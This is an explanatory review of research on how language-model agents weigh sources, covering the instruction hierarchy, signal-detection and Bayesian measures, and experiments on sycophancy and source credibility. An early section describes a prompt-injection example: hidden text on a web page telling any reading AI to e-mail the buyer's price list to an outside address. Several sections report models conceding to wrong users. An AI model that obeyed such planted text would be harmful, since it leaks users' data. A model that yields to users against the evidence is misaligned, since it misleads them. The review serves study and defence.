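# Do language-model agents tell trustworthy messages from untrustworthy ones?

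## What would it take to tell a trustworthy message from an untrustworthy one?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, read web pages, send e-mail and run code, whereas a chatbot only answers. Nearly everything an agent works from is text that somebody else wrote, and some of that text is wrong or malicious. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and security researchers have studied whether agents accept the messages they should and reject the rest. People face a similar problem. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. They argue that the question of what justifies this trust becomes pressing once people get their testimony from agents that rely on other agents.

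Suppose a buyer asks an agent to summarise a valve supplier's web page, and mentions in passing that the valves withstand a pressure of 16 bar. The page contains a false claim that the valves have a safety certificate. It also carries an accurate notice, posted last week, that the old catalogue overstated the pressure rating and that the true figure is 10 bar. Finally, it contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads the page to e-mail the buyer's price list to an outside address.

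A good agent would flag the certificate as unconfirmed in its summary and report the correction, even though it contradicts the buyer. It would not e-mail the price list. The agent can't do all of this if it treats everything on the page the same way. If it accepts everything, it picks up the false certificate along with the correction, and it may also send the e-mail. An agent that dismisses the whole page won't follow the command, but it leaves the buyer with the wrong pressure rating.

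### Believing and obeying

The agent has to decide whether to believe the certificate and the pressure rating, which are assertions, and whether to obey the hidden sentence, which is an instruction. Believing an assertion here means only using it as a premise for what the agent writes and does next. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) draws the same distinction for human speech. Someone who asserts something typically claims enough epistemic authority for the hearer to believe it, while someone who makes a request claims enough practical or moral authority for the hearer to comply.

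A source's reliability, or how often it is right on the subject at hand, helps determine whether the agent should believe its message. Its authority, or its entitlement to direct the agent, helps determine whether the agent should obey. A source can have one without the other. The buyer has authority over the task but no special knowledge of valves, while the supplier's engineers know the pressure rating better than anyone but have no authority over the buyer's agent.

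Three well-known failures fit this scheme. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user against the evidence. An agent that keeps the 16 bar because the buyer said so treats the buyer's authority over the task as knowledge of the facts. *Prompt injection* is text, like the white sentence on the supplier's page, planted in a model's input so that the model obeys it as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. A *jailbreak* is a message that gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid. It often comes from the user, who has some authority, but not enough to permit the request.

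### One stream of text, divided by role tags

A person can easily tell a supplier's page from a phone call from the boss. A language model has less to go on, because it produces its next output from its *context* alone, which is all text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the context as a single stream partitioned into roles. *Role tags* mark the partitions by labeling each stretch of the context as system text, user text, tool output or the model's own earlier words.

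OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes how messages reach the model. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role, and software converts every message into tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model processes it. When the agent in the example opens the supplier's page, the model generates a message addressed to the browser tool. The tool fetches the page, the application adds the page's text to the conversation as a new message with the tool role, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. The buyer's request and the supplier's text are now in the same sequence, with tags marking their roles. The tags don't distinguish the true correction from the false certificate or the planted command, because all three came through the browser.

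The tag also doesn't always show who wrote the text. The application sets it to record the channel through which the text arrived. According to OpenAI, the user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model, and developers may insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced. If the buyer pastes the supplier's page into the chat, the planted command arrives inside a user message.

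The *instruction hierarchy* assigns authority to these roles. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. OpenAI's version has five message roles, all below a set of "root" rules that no message can override.

| Role | Who supplies the text | Authority of instructions in it |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Above developer and user |
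| Developer | The maker of the application | Above the user |
| User | The end user, or data passed in by the application | Binding unless a higher level conflicts |
| Assistant | The model's own earlier output | None by default |
| Tool | A program such as a browser or a code runner | None by default |

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. Quoted text and images have no authority in any message, so the page the buyer pastes has none either, provided the model recognises it as a quotation. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, already contained this principle. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes the rule that a model must treat instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text as information.

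The exception is that a higher role can delegate authority to a lower one, so the simplest defence, ignoring every command in tool output, doesn't work. If the buyer writes "follow the ordering instructions on the supplier's page", some commands on that page become legitimate, and the agent has to follow them to do its job. The agent has to work out what authority the buyer delegated, which here covers placing the order but not sending out the price list.

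The ranking also gives a model little help in deciding what to believe. A web page is at the bottom of the hierarchy but may still be right where the user is wrong. OpenAI covers truthfulness and sycophancy in separate default rules, which a user can override only by explicit instruction. Models also may not always follow the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully match it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

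### Epistemic vigilance

The fullest account of how to judge messages well comes from research on people. Sperber and colleagues propose that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which means evaluating the source and content of a message before accepting it. Their argument is evolutionary. Speakers and hearers rarely have identical interests, and a speaker gains from saying whatever produces the desired effect, true or false. Without protection against this, hearers would stop benefiting from listening, and communication on the human scale could not have lasted.

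Vigilance toward the source means checking that an informant is both competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both qualities vary with the topic and the occasion. One of the paper's examples is a woman whose word on Japanese prints is generally good, but less so when she has a print to sell. The valve supplier is likewise highly competent on valves but has a motive to overstate their merits. A seller gains by claiming a certificate and loses by admitting to a lower pressure rating, so a reader who considers the source carefully should believe the correction to the rating more readily than the certificate claim, although both come from the same supplier.

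Vigilance toward the content works by checking coherence. To understand a sentence, a hearer calls up related background knowledge, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that the hearer can use the same knowledge to test, with little effort, whether the sentence is believable. When a new claim contradicts what the hearer already thinks, the outcome depends on how confident the hearer is in the old belief and in the source. If the source is unreliable, the hearer can simply drop the claim. If the source is authoritative and the old belief is weak, the hearer corrects the belief. It is harder when the hearer is confident in both, because they then have to revise either the belief or their trust in the source. An agent that has just read "16 bar" from its user and "10 bar" from the manufacturer is close to this last case.

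This vigilance is different from distrust. The paper calls it "the opposite of blind trust" and compares it to walking on a crowded pavement, where people walk close together without fear because everyone keeps a low-level watch on everyone else's path. A distrustful person would stay at home. A test of vigilance has to check whether a listener accepts the correction as well as whether it rejects a false certificate, because a distrustful listener would reject both.

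In this theory, competence, benevolence and coherence are grounds for believing a message, but an agent also has to decide which commands to follow. A competent and well-meaning stranger can give a command without having any authority over the agent. A model could therefore be excellent at judging assertions and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### How well people do it

Psychologists disagree about how vigilant people are, and their views give a standard for judging models. Daniel Gilbert, following Spinoza, argued that understanding a statement includes believing it at first, and that disbelieving it is a second step that takes effort. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues recount, his participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal FALSE,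 participants tended to remember the false sentence as true. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested more serious judgements, including prison sentences for the defendant in a crime report that contained false statements. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, readers who had to watch for a digit at the same time recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Undistracted readers recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years. The false statements were labelled for both groups, but the distracted group made far less use of the labels.

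Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built on Gilbert's work. Levine (2014) proposes in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* that people presume honesty and do not consider that someone might be lying until something triggers suspicion. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary on his website, he traces the idea to his first experiment, published in 1990, in which he and Steven McCornack raised participants' suspicion and found that even the most suspicious group leaned toward believing. He reports that he has never found a lean toward disbelief in his own data, and that people in most experiments detect lies only slightly better than chance. He once attributed the presumption of honesty to lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation could not function without that presumption.

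By contrast, Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, argues that people check messages against what they already believe and adjust their trust to the source's competence and benevolence. One of his arguments is that the Hopi experiment was flawed because nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the design in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Studies of children also support this view. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, most of them trusted what they saw over a series of adults who gave false answers.

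The most exact evidence on this side concerns motive. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* models a speaker who chooses what to recommend by a weighted sum, λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's reward), where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. An ideal listener reasons backwards from the recommendation. If a selfish speaker stood to earn a large bonus, the bonus explains the advice, so the advice reveals little about the product. In the first of two experiments, 626 American adults judged recommendations, for instance of a credit card, from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner who would receive a bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants believed the advice less when the bonus was larger, but this effect was weaker when the adviser was close to them. Average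 judgements correlated with the model's predictions at .94 to .99 in the three scenarios, although the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the same data. A more telling result is that incentives raised trust when speaker and listener shared the pay-off, since general suspicion of people with something to gain would have lowered it.

Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the credit-card study drew participants' attention to the speaker's motive, whereas Levine asks whether people become suspicious when nobody mentions a motive. Sperber and colleagues raise a broader objection, that people who examine messages only when circumstances call for it must already be vigilant to notice those circumstances. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival account in which people reason from whatever information they have. They find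 that the two theories posit very different mental processes but agree on many predictions about behaviour. Overall, people seem to lean toward accepting messages, but to judge trustworthiness well when they know something about the source, care about the answer and have attention to spare.

### Three hypotheses about models

The same possibilities exist for language models. The most favourable hypothesis is that models weigh both source and content, so that a claim would influence a model more when its source has a good record, and less when the speaker stands to gain or the claim conflicts with what the model knows. To support this hypothesis, the evidence has to show both that models accept trustworthy messages and that they resist untrustworthy ones. A model that rejects every correction would do well on a test containing only false claims. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity (d′),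 which is how well a model tells good messages from bad, separately from bias (c), which is how willing it is to accept messages in general.

Another hypothesis is that models follow whatever is in their context. Training rewards a model for output that fits the preceding text, whether that text contains a false certificate or a true correction. If so, changing the source of a message but not its wording should have little effect on whether a model follows it. Features that have no bearing on truth, such as how confident the message sounds, how often it is repeated or where it appears in the context, should have a large effect.

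The remaining hypothesis is that models can judge whether a message is trustworthy but do not use that judgement. Such a model would answer sensibly if asked whether a supplier's own page is good evidence of a safety certificate, but would still list the certificate as fact when asked for a summary. Similarly, Gilbert's distracted readers had the label "false" in front of them but chose prison sentences that did not reflect it. A test of behaviour alone cannot distinguish this from credulity, so the experimenter has to ask the same model both to assess a message and to use it, then compare the results.

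## How is discrimination measured separately from readiness to agree?

If a test only counts how often users argue an agent out of correct answers, an agent that rejects every challenge gets a perfect score, although nobody can correct its mistakes. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, point out that most earlier evaluations have this flaw. A few also report how often an agent accepts valid corrections, but they don't combine the two rates, and both fall when an agent concedes less.

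A single accuracy score also hides whether a model acts too often or too rarely. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to use a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, score 0.65 and 0.64 on it, but they err in opposite directions. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

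Research on people makes the same distinction. According to *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, a person may accept false claims because they can't tell true from false, or because they have a low threshold for accepting any claim. Someone who can't tell the difference will also reject many true claims, so researchers need responses to both true and false claims to know which problem a person has.

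### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for measuring discrimination separately from readiness to agree. Psychologists first used it to study whether listeners could hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how the theory helped explain why radiologists classified the same X-rays differently. Part of the reason was that some were more willing than others to call an image abnormal.

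Applying the theory to agents requires some conversations in which the user is right and others in which the user is wrong. Basta and colleagues get both by asking a model each question four times and keeping only the questions on which all four answers agree. A simulated user then pushes the model toward a fixed wrong answer if it was correct, or toward the right answer if it was incorrect, using the same words in both cases. The model concedes only if it adopts the user's answer, so hedging or switching to a third answer doesn't count. The hit rate, H, is the share of conversations with a right user in which the model concedes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for conversations with a wrong user.

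The theory assumes that each challenge gives the agent some conviction that the user is right, and that the agent concedes when this conviction passes a threshold called the criterion. In the usual version of the model, conviction varies between conversations and follows one bell curve for users who are wrong and another, equally wide but centred higher, for users who are right. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the criterion.

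Both can be worked out from H and F. Put the centre of the wrong-user curve at 0, the centre of the right-user curve at d′ and the criterion at λ. The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. The part of the wrong-user curve above λ is F, which gives z(F) = −λ. The part of the right-user curve above λ is H, which gives z(H) = d′ − λ. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

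d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint is at d′/2, so the criterion's distance from it is λ − d′/2, which comes to:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means the agent concedes readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to concede. Three invented agents show how the numbers vary.

| Agent | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Resistant | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | +1.06 |
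| Selective | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | +0.82 |

For the compliant agent, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The difference, d′, is 0.44, and minus half the sum is −1.06. This agent would do very well on a test of only valid corrections, since it accepts nine out of ten, and the resistant agent would do very well on a test of only manipulation, but they are equally poor at telling valid corrections from manipulation. The selective agent accepts far fewer corrections than the compliant one, but it gives in to only one wrong user in twenty and discriminates much better than either. For an agent that refuses everybody, H and F are both zero, and most researchers set its d′ to 0.

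The difference between H and F shrinks as an agent becomes more biased in either direction, even if its sensitivity stays the same, so it can't replace d′. An unbiased agent with a d′ of 0.44 concedes to 58.7% of users who are right and 41.3% of those who are wrong, a gap of about 17 points. For the compliant and resistant agents, the gap is 10 points.

Levine and Mercier disagree about how gullible people are, but both could be right. Levine's claim that people presume honesty is mostly about readiness to agree (c), while Mercier's claim that they adjust their trust to the source is about discrimination (d′).

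The right value of c depends on how often the users who object are right and how serious a mistake would be. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. An agent that makes bank transfers could reasonably have a higher c than one that corrects spelling, though a higher d′ is better for both.

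### When d′ and c mislead

Both measures become unreliable when an agent nearly always concedes or nearly always refuses. Basta and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B conceded in 96 to 100% of conversations under pressure, whether the user was right or wrong. A rate of exactly 1 has an infinite z, so they add half a concession and one conversation to each set before computing the rates. This makes z finite but not precise. In a set of 150 conversations, going from 149 to 150 concessions changes z by almost 0.4, which is nearly the whole d′ of the compliant agent, while one more concession near the middle of the range changes it by less than 0.02. Basta and colleagues therefore treat Llama's d′ and c as uninterpretable.

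A subtler problem is that H comes from questions the model got wrong and F from questions it got right, and the questions it got wrong may be harder. A model that is less sure of its wrong answers would give them up more easily, and so would have a positive d′ without assessing the user's message at all. Basta and colleagues therefore call d′ an operational measure, not direct evidence that an agent recognises a valid correction.

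Dong and colleagues avoid much of this with their test FLIPACT, which keeps the knowledge the same and changes the situation. One question asks whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and its partner asks the same question about a dangerously wet room. FLIPACT also addresses a weakness of c, which depends on each benchmark's mix of examples and so can't be compared between benchmarks. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, and the criterion is the score at which a model's fitted rate of "yes" answers crosses one half. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of zero on this scale. The researchers could shift several models' criteria by altering their internal activations, without a significant change in sensitivity. This suggests that sensitivity and the criterion are separable in language models as well as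 in the algebra.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose an agent's conviction varies one and a half times as much when the user is right as when the user is wrong, and the centres are one unit apart. With the criterion at the centre of the wrong-user curve, H is 0.75, F is 0.50 and the formula gives a d′ of 0.67. If a warning in the prompt raises the criterion by 1.5 units, H falls to 0.37 and F to 0.07. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.17, which suggests much better discrimination even though the agent has only become stricter.

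Stanislaw and Todorov explain that yes-or-no answers are not enough to check this assumption. The experimenter has to collect graded ratings, such as how confident the agent is that the user is right, and compute H and F at several cut-offs. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity independently of bias. An area of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Basta and colleagues did not test the assumption.

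Confidence ratings can reveal discrimination that yes-or-no answers hide. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave areas under the ROC curve of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could often rank the messages correctly even though it rarely labelled one as AI. GPT-5.4-mini's areas were 0.20 to 0.34, below the chance level of 0.5, so it tended to rank the messages in the wrong order. Bias can't explain a result below chance, because a shift in the criterion affects every message alike.

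### How far should advice move an answer?

Signal detection shows whether an agent concedes more to users who are right than to those who are wrong, but not how much weight it should give a particular message. When the source's accuracy is known, probability theory gives that weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this to set a standard for weighing advice on multiple-choice questions.

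Take a question with four options and a source that names the correct one with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks evenly among the three incorrect options. Suppose that it names option B. If B is correct, the chance of this happening was r. If another option is correct, the chance was (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 3r/(1 − r), and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds on B by that number. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplication becomes addition, so the advice should shift the log-odds by a fixed amount:

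shift = log(3r/(1 − r))

| Source is right | Odds on B multiply by | Shift in log-odds | A belief of 50% in B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 27 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 25% of the time | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10% of the time | 1/3 | −1.1 | 25% |

A source that is right 25% of the time on four options does no better than guessing, so its advice should not change the agent's belief. A source that is right 10% of the time does worse than guessing, so when it names B, the agent should think B less likely. The shift in log-odds doesn't depend on what the agent believed before, but the change in probability does. Advice from a source that is right 90% of the time should raise a 50% belief in the option it names to 96%, and a 10% belief to 75%.

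Guo and colleagues test models against this standard by inserting a statement that an independent predictor has a certain accuracy and has chosen a certain option. The stated accuracy takes nine values from 0% to 100%, while the suggested option stays the same. For each question, they sample a model's answer at least 200 times with the statement and at least 200 times without it, and compare how often it picks the suggested option. A model that weighs reliability should shift further toward that option as the percentage rises, and should shift away from it below 25%. A model that simply agrees would shift toward it by the same amount at every percentage. The two small models they tested behaved much more like the model that simply agrees.

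The standard applies only if the model should believe the stated percentage. Anyone can write that a source is 99% accurate, so a vigilant reader would want to know who is making the claim. Doubt about the label can change the correct response. If an agent thinks a source labelled 10% accurate is equally likely to be 10% or 70% accurate, the average is 40%, and the right shift is +0.7 instead of −1.1. A small move toward a supposedly bad source is therefore not always an error. Responding almost identically to 5% and 95% is harder to justify, since that would make sense only if the label were almost uninformative. The standard also assumes that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. If both tend to choose the same wrong option, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

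### The swap test

Another way to find out whether a source's record matters is to exchange the records of two sources and see whether the model's choice changes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, do this in invented scenarios where two sources disagree. One source reports A and the other reports B. In one version, the source reporting A has been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the source reporting B in 4 of 8. The other version exchanges these records and leaves the reports, their timing and the quality of the evidence alone. The swap effect is:

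Pr(model chooses B, when B's source has the better record) − Pr(model chooses B, when A's source has the better record)

A model that chooses B 70% of the time when B has the better record and 40% of the time when the records are swapped has a swap effect of 30 percentage points. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one that ignores the records scores 0. A general preference for B cancels out, so a model that chooses B 80% of the time in both versions also scores 0. Each scenario is compared with its own swapped version, which avoids the problem of H and F coming from different questions.

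Zhang and colleagues do not mark either choice as correct, because a source with the weaker record may still be right this time. The test measures how much a record influences the model's choice, not how much it should. In the simplest case, where only A and B are possible and nothing else favours either, the better source's answer is 87.5% likely if the records are taken at face value. A model that always picked the likelier answer would score 100, and one that picked each answer in proportion to its probability would score 75. Eight earlier reports are a short record, so a cautious reader might put the probability somewhat lower. A score near zero is still hard to defend if the model has no other reason to prefer one report.

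The researchers also ask each model, in a separate request, which source has the better record. Without this question, a swap effect of zero could mean either that the model misread the records or that it read them correctly but didn't use them. A model that names the better source in both versions but chooses the same answer each time fits the hypothesis that models can judge trustworthiness without acting on it.

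## Do models give more weight to sources with a better record?

Some models give more weight to sources with a better record, while others hardly react to the record even though they can identify the better source. Zhang and colleagues ran the swap test on 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. Eight of the models named the better of two sources about 99 to 100% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed these models' choices by anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points.

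In one scenario, a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two observers later give conflicting reports of where it was at 12:00. The model has to say which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column of figures is a percentage, and the others show the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a claim.

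| Model | Names the better source | Records swapped | Report repeated | Second report made independent | Claim placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −23.0 | 42.3 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 35.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
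| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 58.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 | −8.2 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better record every time. GPT-5.4 identified that source just as reliably, but its choices moved by only 6.3 points. Misreading doesn't explain the low scores, because Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect was still 0.7 points in the scenarios where it had correctly named the better source in both versions. This is consistent with models judging trustworthiness without acting on the judgement.

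The recognition scores overstate how well some models compare records, because they cover only cases where the two records differed. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, GPT-5.4 recognised the tie in 4.3% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B never did. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 recognised ties at least 99% of the time. The researchers didn't let the Qwen models reason before answering, but ran the commercial models with their providers' own settings, so reasoning may explain part of the gap between Qwen and GPT-6 Sol.

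### Is a zero swap effect an error?

Models don't always give more weight to the source with the better record, because a model can have a good reason to name the same cabinet in both versions. The better observer's report multiplies the odds on the cabinet it names by 7, and the other observer's report doesn't change them. So if nothing else favours either cabinet, the best guess should change with the records.

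However, the model also has the trusted record from 10:00. Suppose that record shows the binder in the upper cabinet, which alone makes the upper cabinet ten times as likely as the lower one at 14:00. The odds for the upper cabinet are then 70 to 1 if the better observer reports "upper" and still 10 to 7 if it reports "lower". A model that gives its best guess would answer "upper" both times, so its swap effect would be zero. The factor of 7 for the better observer may also be too high, because both observations in the swap test lack part of the label that identifies the object.

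Another defence of the models is that the question is ambiguous. It asks which location "the supplied evidence" better supports, and a model could take that to mean only the two observations, not the observers' past performance. Two of the Qwen models started using the records, with swap effects of about 65 points, after the researchers restated the facts and told the models to consider each source's history.

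Neither defence fits Qwen3.5-27B well. It was 44 points more likely to choose a claim when the claim came last. Paragraph order should have made no difference if the 10:00 record had settled the matter, or if the model had been comparing only the observations. The evidence is indirect because the order test uses other versions of the scenarios, but it suggests that paragraph order, which is irrelevant, influenced the model's choices in place of the source's record. The zero for Qwen3.8-27B is harder to call an error, since order moved its choices by only 8 points.

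### Copies and independent evidence

How much a report should count also depends on where it came from. Reports from two people who each looked in the cabinet are better evidence than a report from one, but a second person who only repeats what the first one saw adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing two speakers who relay the same observation with two who each relay a separate one.

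GPT-5.4 distinguished independent reports from repeated ones better than any other model in the table. Making the second report independent moved its choices by 75 points, while repeating a report moved them by less than 3. General inattention to where reports come from therefore can't explain why it almost ignored the sources' records. Claude Opus 4.7 made more use of the records, but repetition moved its choices by 17 points. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol's choices 23 points in the opposite direction, which is also unjustified, because a copy is not evidence for or against a claim. Ranking these models on a single scale from gullible to vigilant would therefore be misleading.

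Most of these differences disappeared when another trusted record gave the binder's location at 14:00. All seven models in the table then answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The models differ in how they weigh evidence that doesn't settle the answer.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

An agent seldom knows how often a source has been right. More often, it can see only what kind of source a text comes from, such as a ministry, a newspaper or an online user. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether the kind of source affects which of two conflicting facts a model accepts. The test used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

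In each test, the researchers show a model two tables about the same invented person, building or product. The tables differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the two alternatives are chosen to be about equally plausible. Because the facts are fictional, the model can't have learned the answer in training. The sources are fictional too: government offices and newspapers in made-up towns, people with common American names, and usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measure the probability the model gives each answer without sources, then add the sources and measure how much the probabilities change. They show every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first or second table cancels out.

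Government sources ranked first overall and newspapers second, followed by named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available", and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

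So the models do use the identity of a source, but this falls short of vigilance as Sperber and colleagues describe it, in which a source's competence depends on the subject. A civil registry, for example, is a good authority on a date of birth but a poor one on whether the registry is well run. A large following shows that a source reaches many people, but it is weak evidence that the source is accurate. Schuster and colleagues agree that no single ranking suits every topic. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

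The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any conflicting facts. Of 195 comparisons between a model's stated rating and its choices, 139 showed a rating that went in the same direction as the choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two went in opposite directions. Most of these reversals involved models whose choices had been unusual. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had favoured younger people over older ones in their choices, unlike the other models, but rated older people as more credible. The models' credibility judgements matched their choices more closely here than in the swap test, although the choices reflected those judgements only weakly.

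Nothing in the tables shows which one is right, so a careful reader might decline to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59% without sources and 46% with them. Even with this option, eleven models ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as before.

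### Repetition by a weak source

Models can lose their preference for a better source when a worse one repeats its claim. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government office and two identical copies of a conflicting table, both from the same social media user. All 13 models favoured the user's version, and the repetition shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points.

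Two further versions of the test show that repeating the text caused far more of the shift than adding a second source. When two different users each supplied a copy of the table, the average shift was 34 points, hardly more than when one user supplied both. When the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government. The hypothesis that models follow whatever is in their context predicts this result. People also tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Telling the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice reduced its effect, but in most cases the weaker source's repeated claim still distorted the original ranking.

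Repetition had much less effect in the binder scenarios, where it moved five of the seven models in the table by 7 points or less. One possible reason is that those scenarios state which original observation each message passes on, so the model doesn't have to work out that a report is a copy. Another is that the models are newer. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately. An ordinary web search is closer to the conditions that Schuster and colleagues tested, because ten pages may repeat one press release without saying so.

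### A professor, a friend and a dog

In both of these experiments, the model has to choose between outside sources, but an agent often already has its own answer when somebody suggests another. Guo and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects from MMLU. To each question they added a sentence saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thinks the answer is a particular option, which could be right or wrong. They used 800 questions for each of three small models, let the models reason before answering, and sampled up to 500 answers per question in each condition.

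A suggestion from the dog raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4 E2B. One of Qwen's reasoning traces includes the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A friend had nearly the same effect as the dog, while a professor raised the log-odds by 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's effect of 2.40 in Qwen multiplies the odds by 11, which takes a belief of 50% to 92%. A shift of that size would be the right response to a source that picks the correct option 79% of the time, according to the formula in the previous section.

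The average shift was nearly the same whether the model had initially given the suggested answer a probability of 10%, 90% or something in between. Bayes' rule requires a constant shift for a source of fixed reliability, so these models' updates have roughly the right form but the wrong size. The shift also varied widely between questions. The dog and the friend tended to sway a model on the same questions, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the three models, so how far a model moved depended heavily on the question, whoever made the suggestion.

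A dog's reliability is a matter of common sense, so the test in which the source's accuracy is stated is more exact. That test uses a separate set of 200 questions per model. The table compares the average shifts in log-odds with those that Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the option out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
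| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

When a source's stated accuracy is 95%, Qwen shifts toward the suggested option by almost exactly the right amount, so a test that used only good sources would have made it look well calibrated. But at stated accuracies of 25% and below, where it should not move toward that option, it still moves half to two-thirds as far as it does at 95%. Doubt about the stated percentage could justify a small shift toward the option at 0%, but Qwen's shift would be justified only if a predictor described as always wrong were right 71% of the time. Gemma gives good sources too little weight and bad ones too much.

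The models could move away from an option when the prompt told them to. When the professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. An option named by a predictor with 0% accuracy must also be wrong, but the models have to infer this, and they did not move away from the option in that case.

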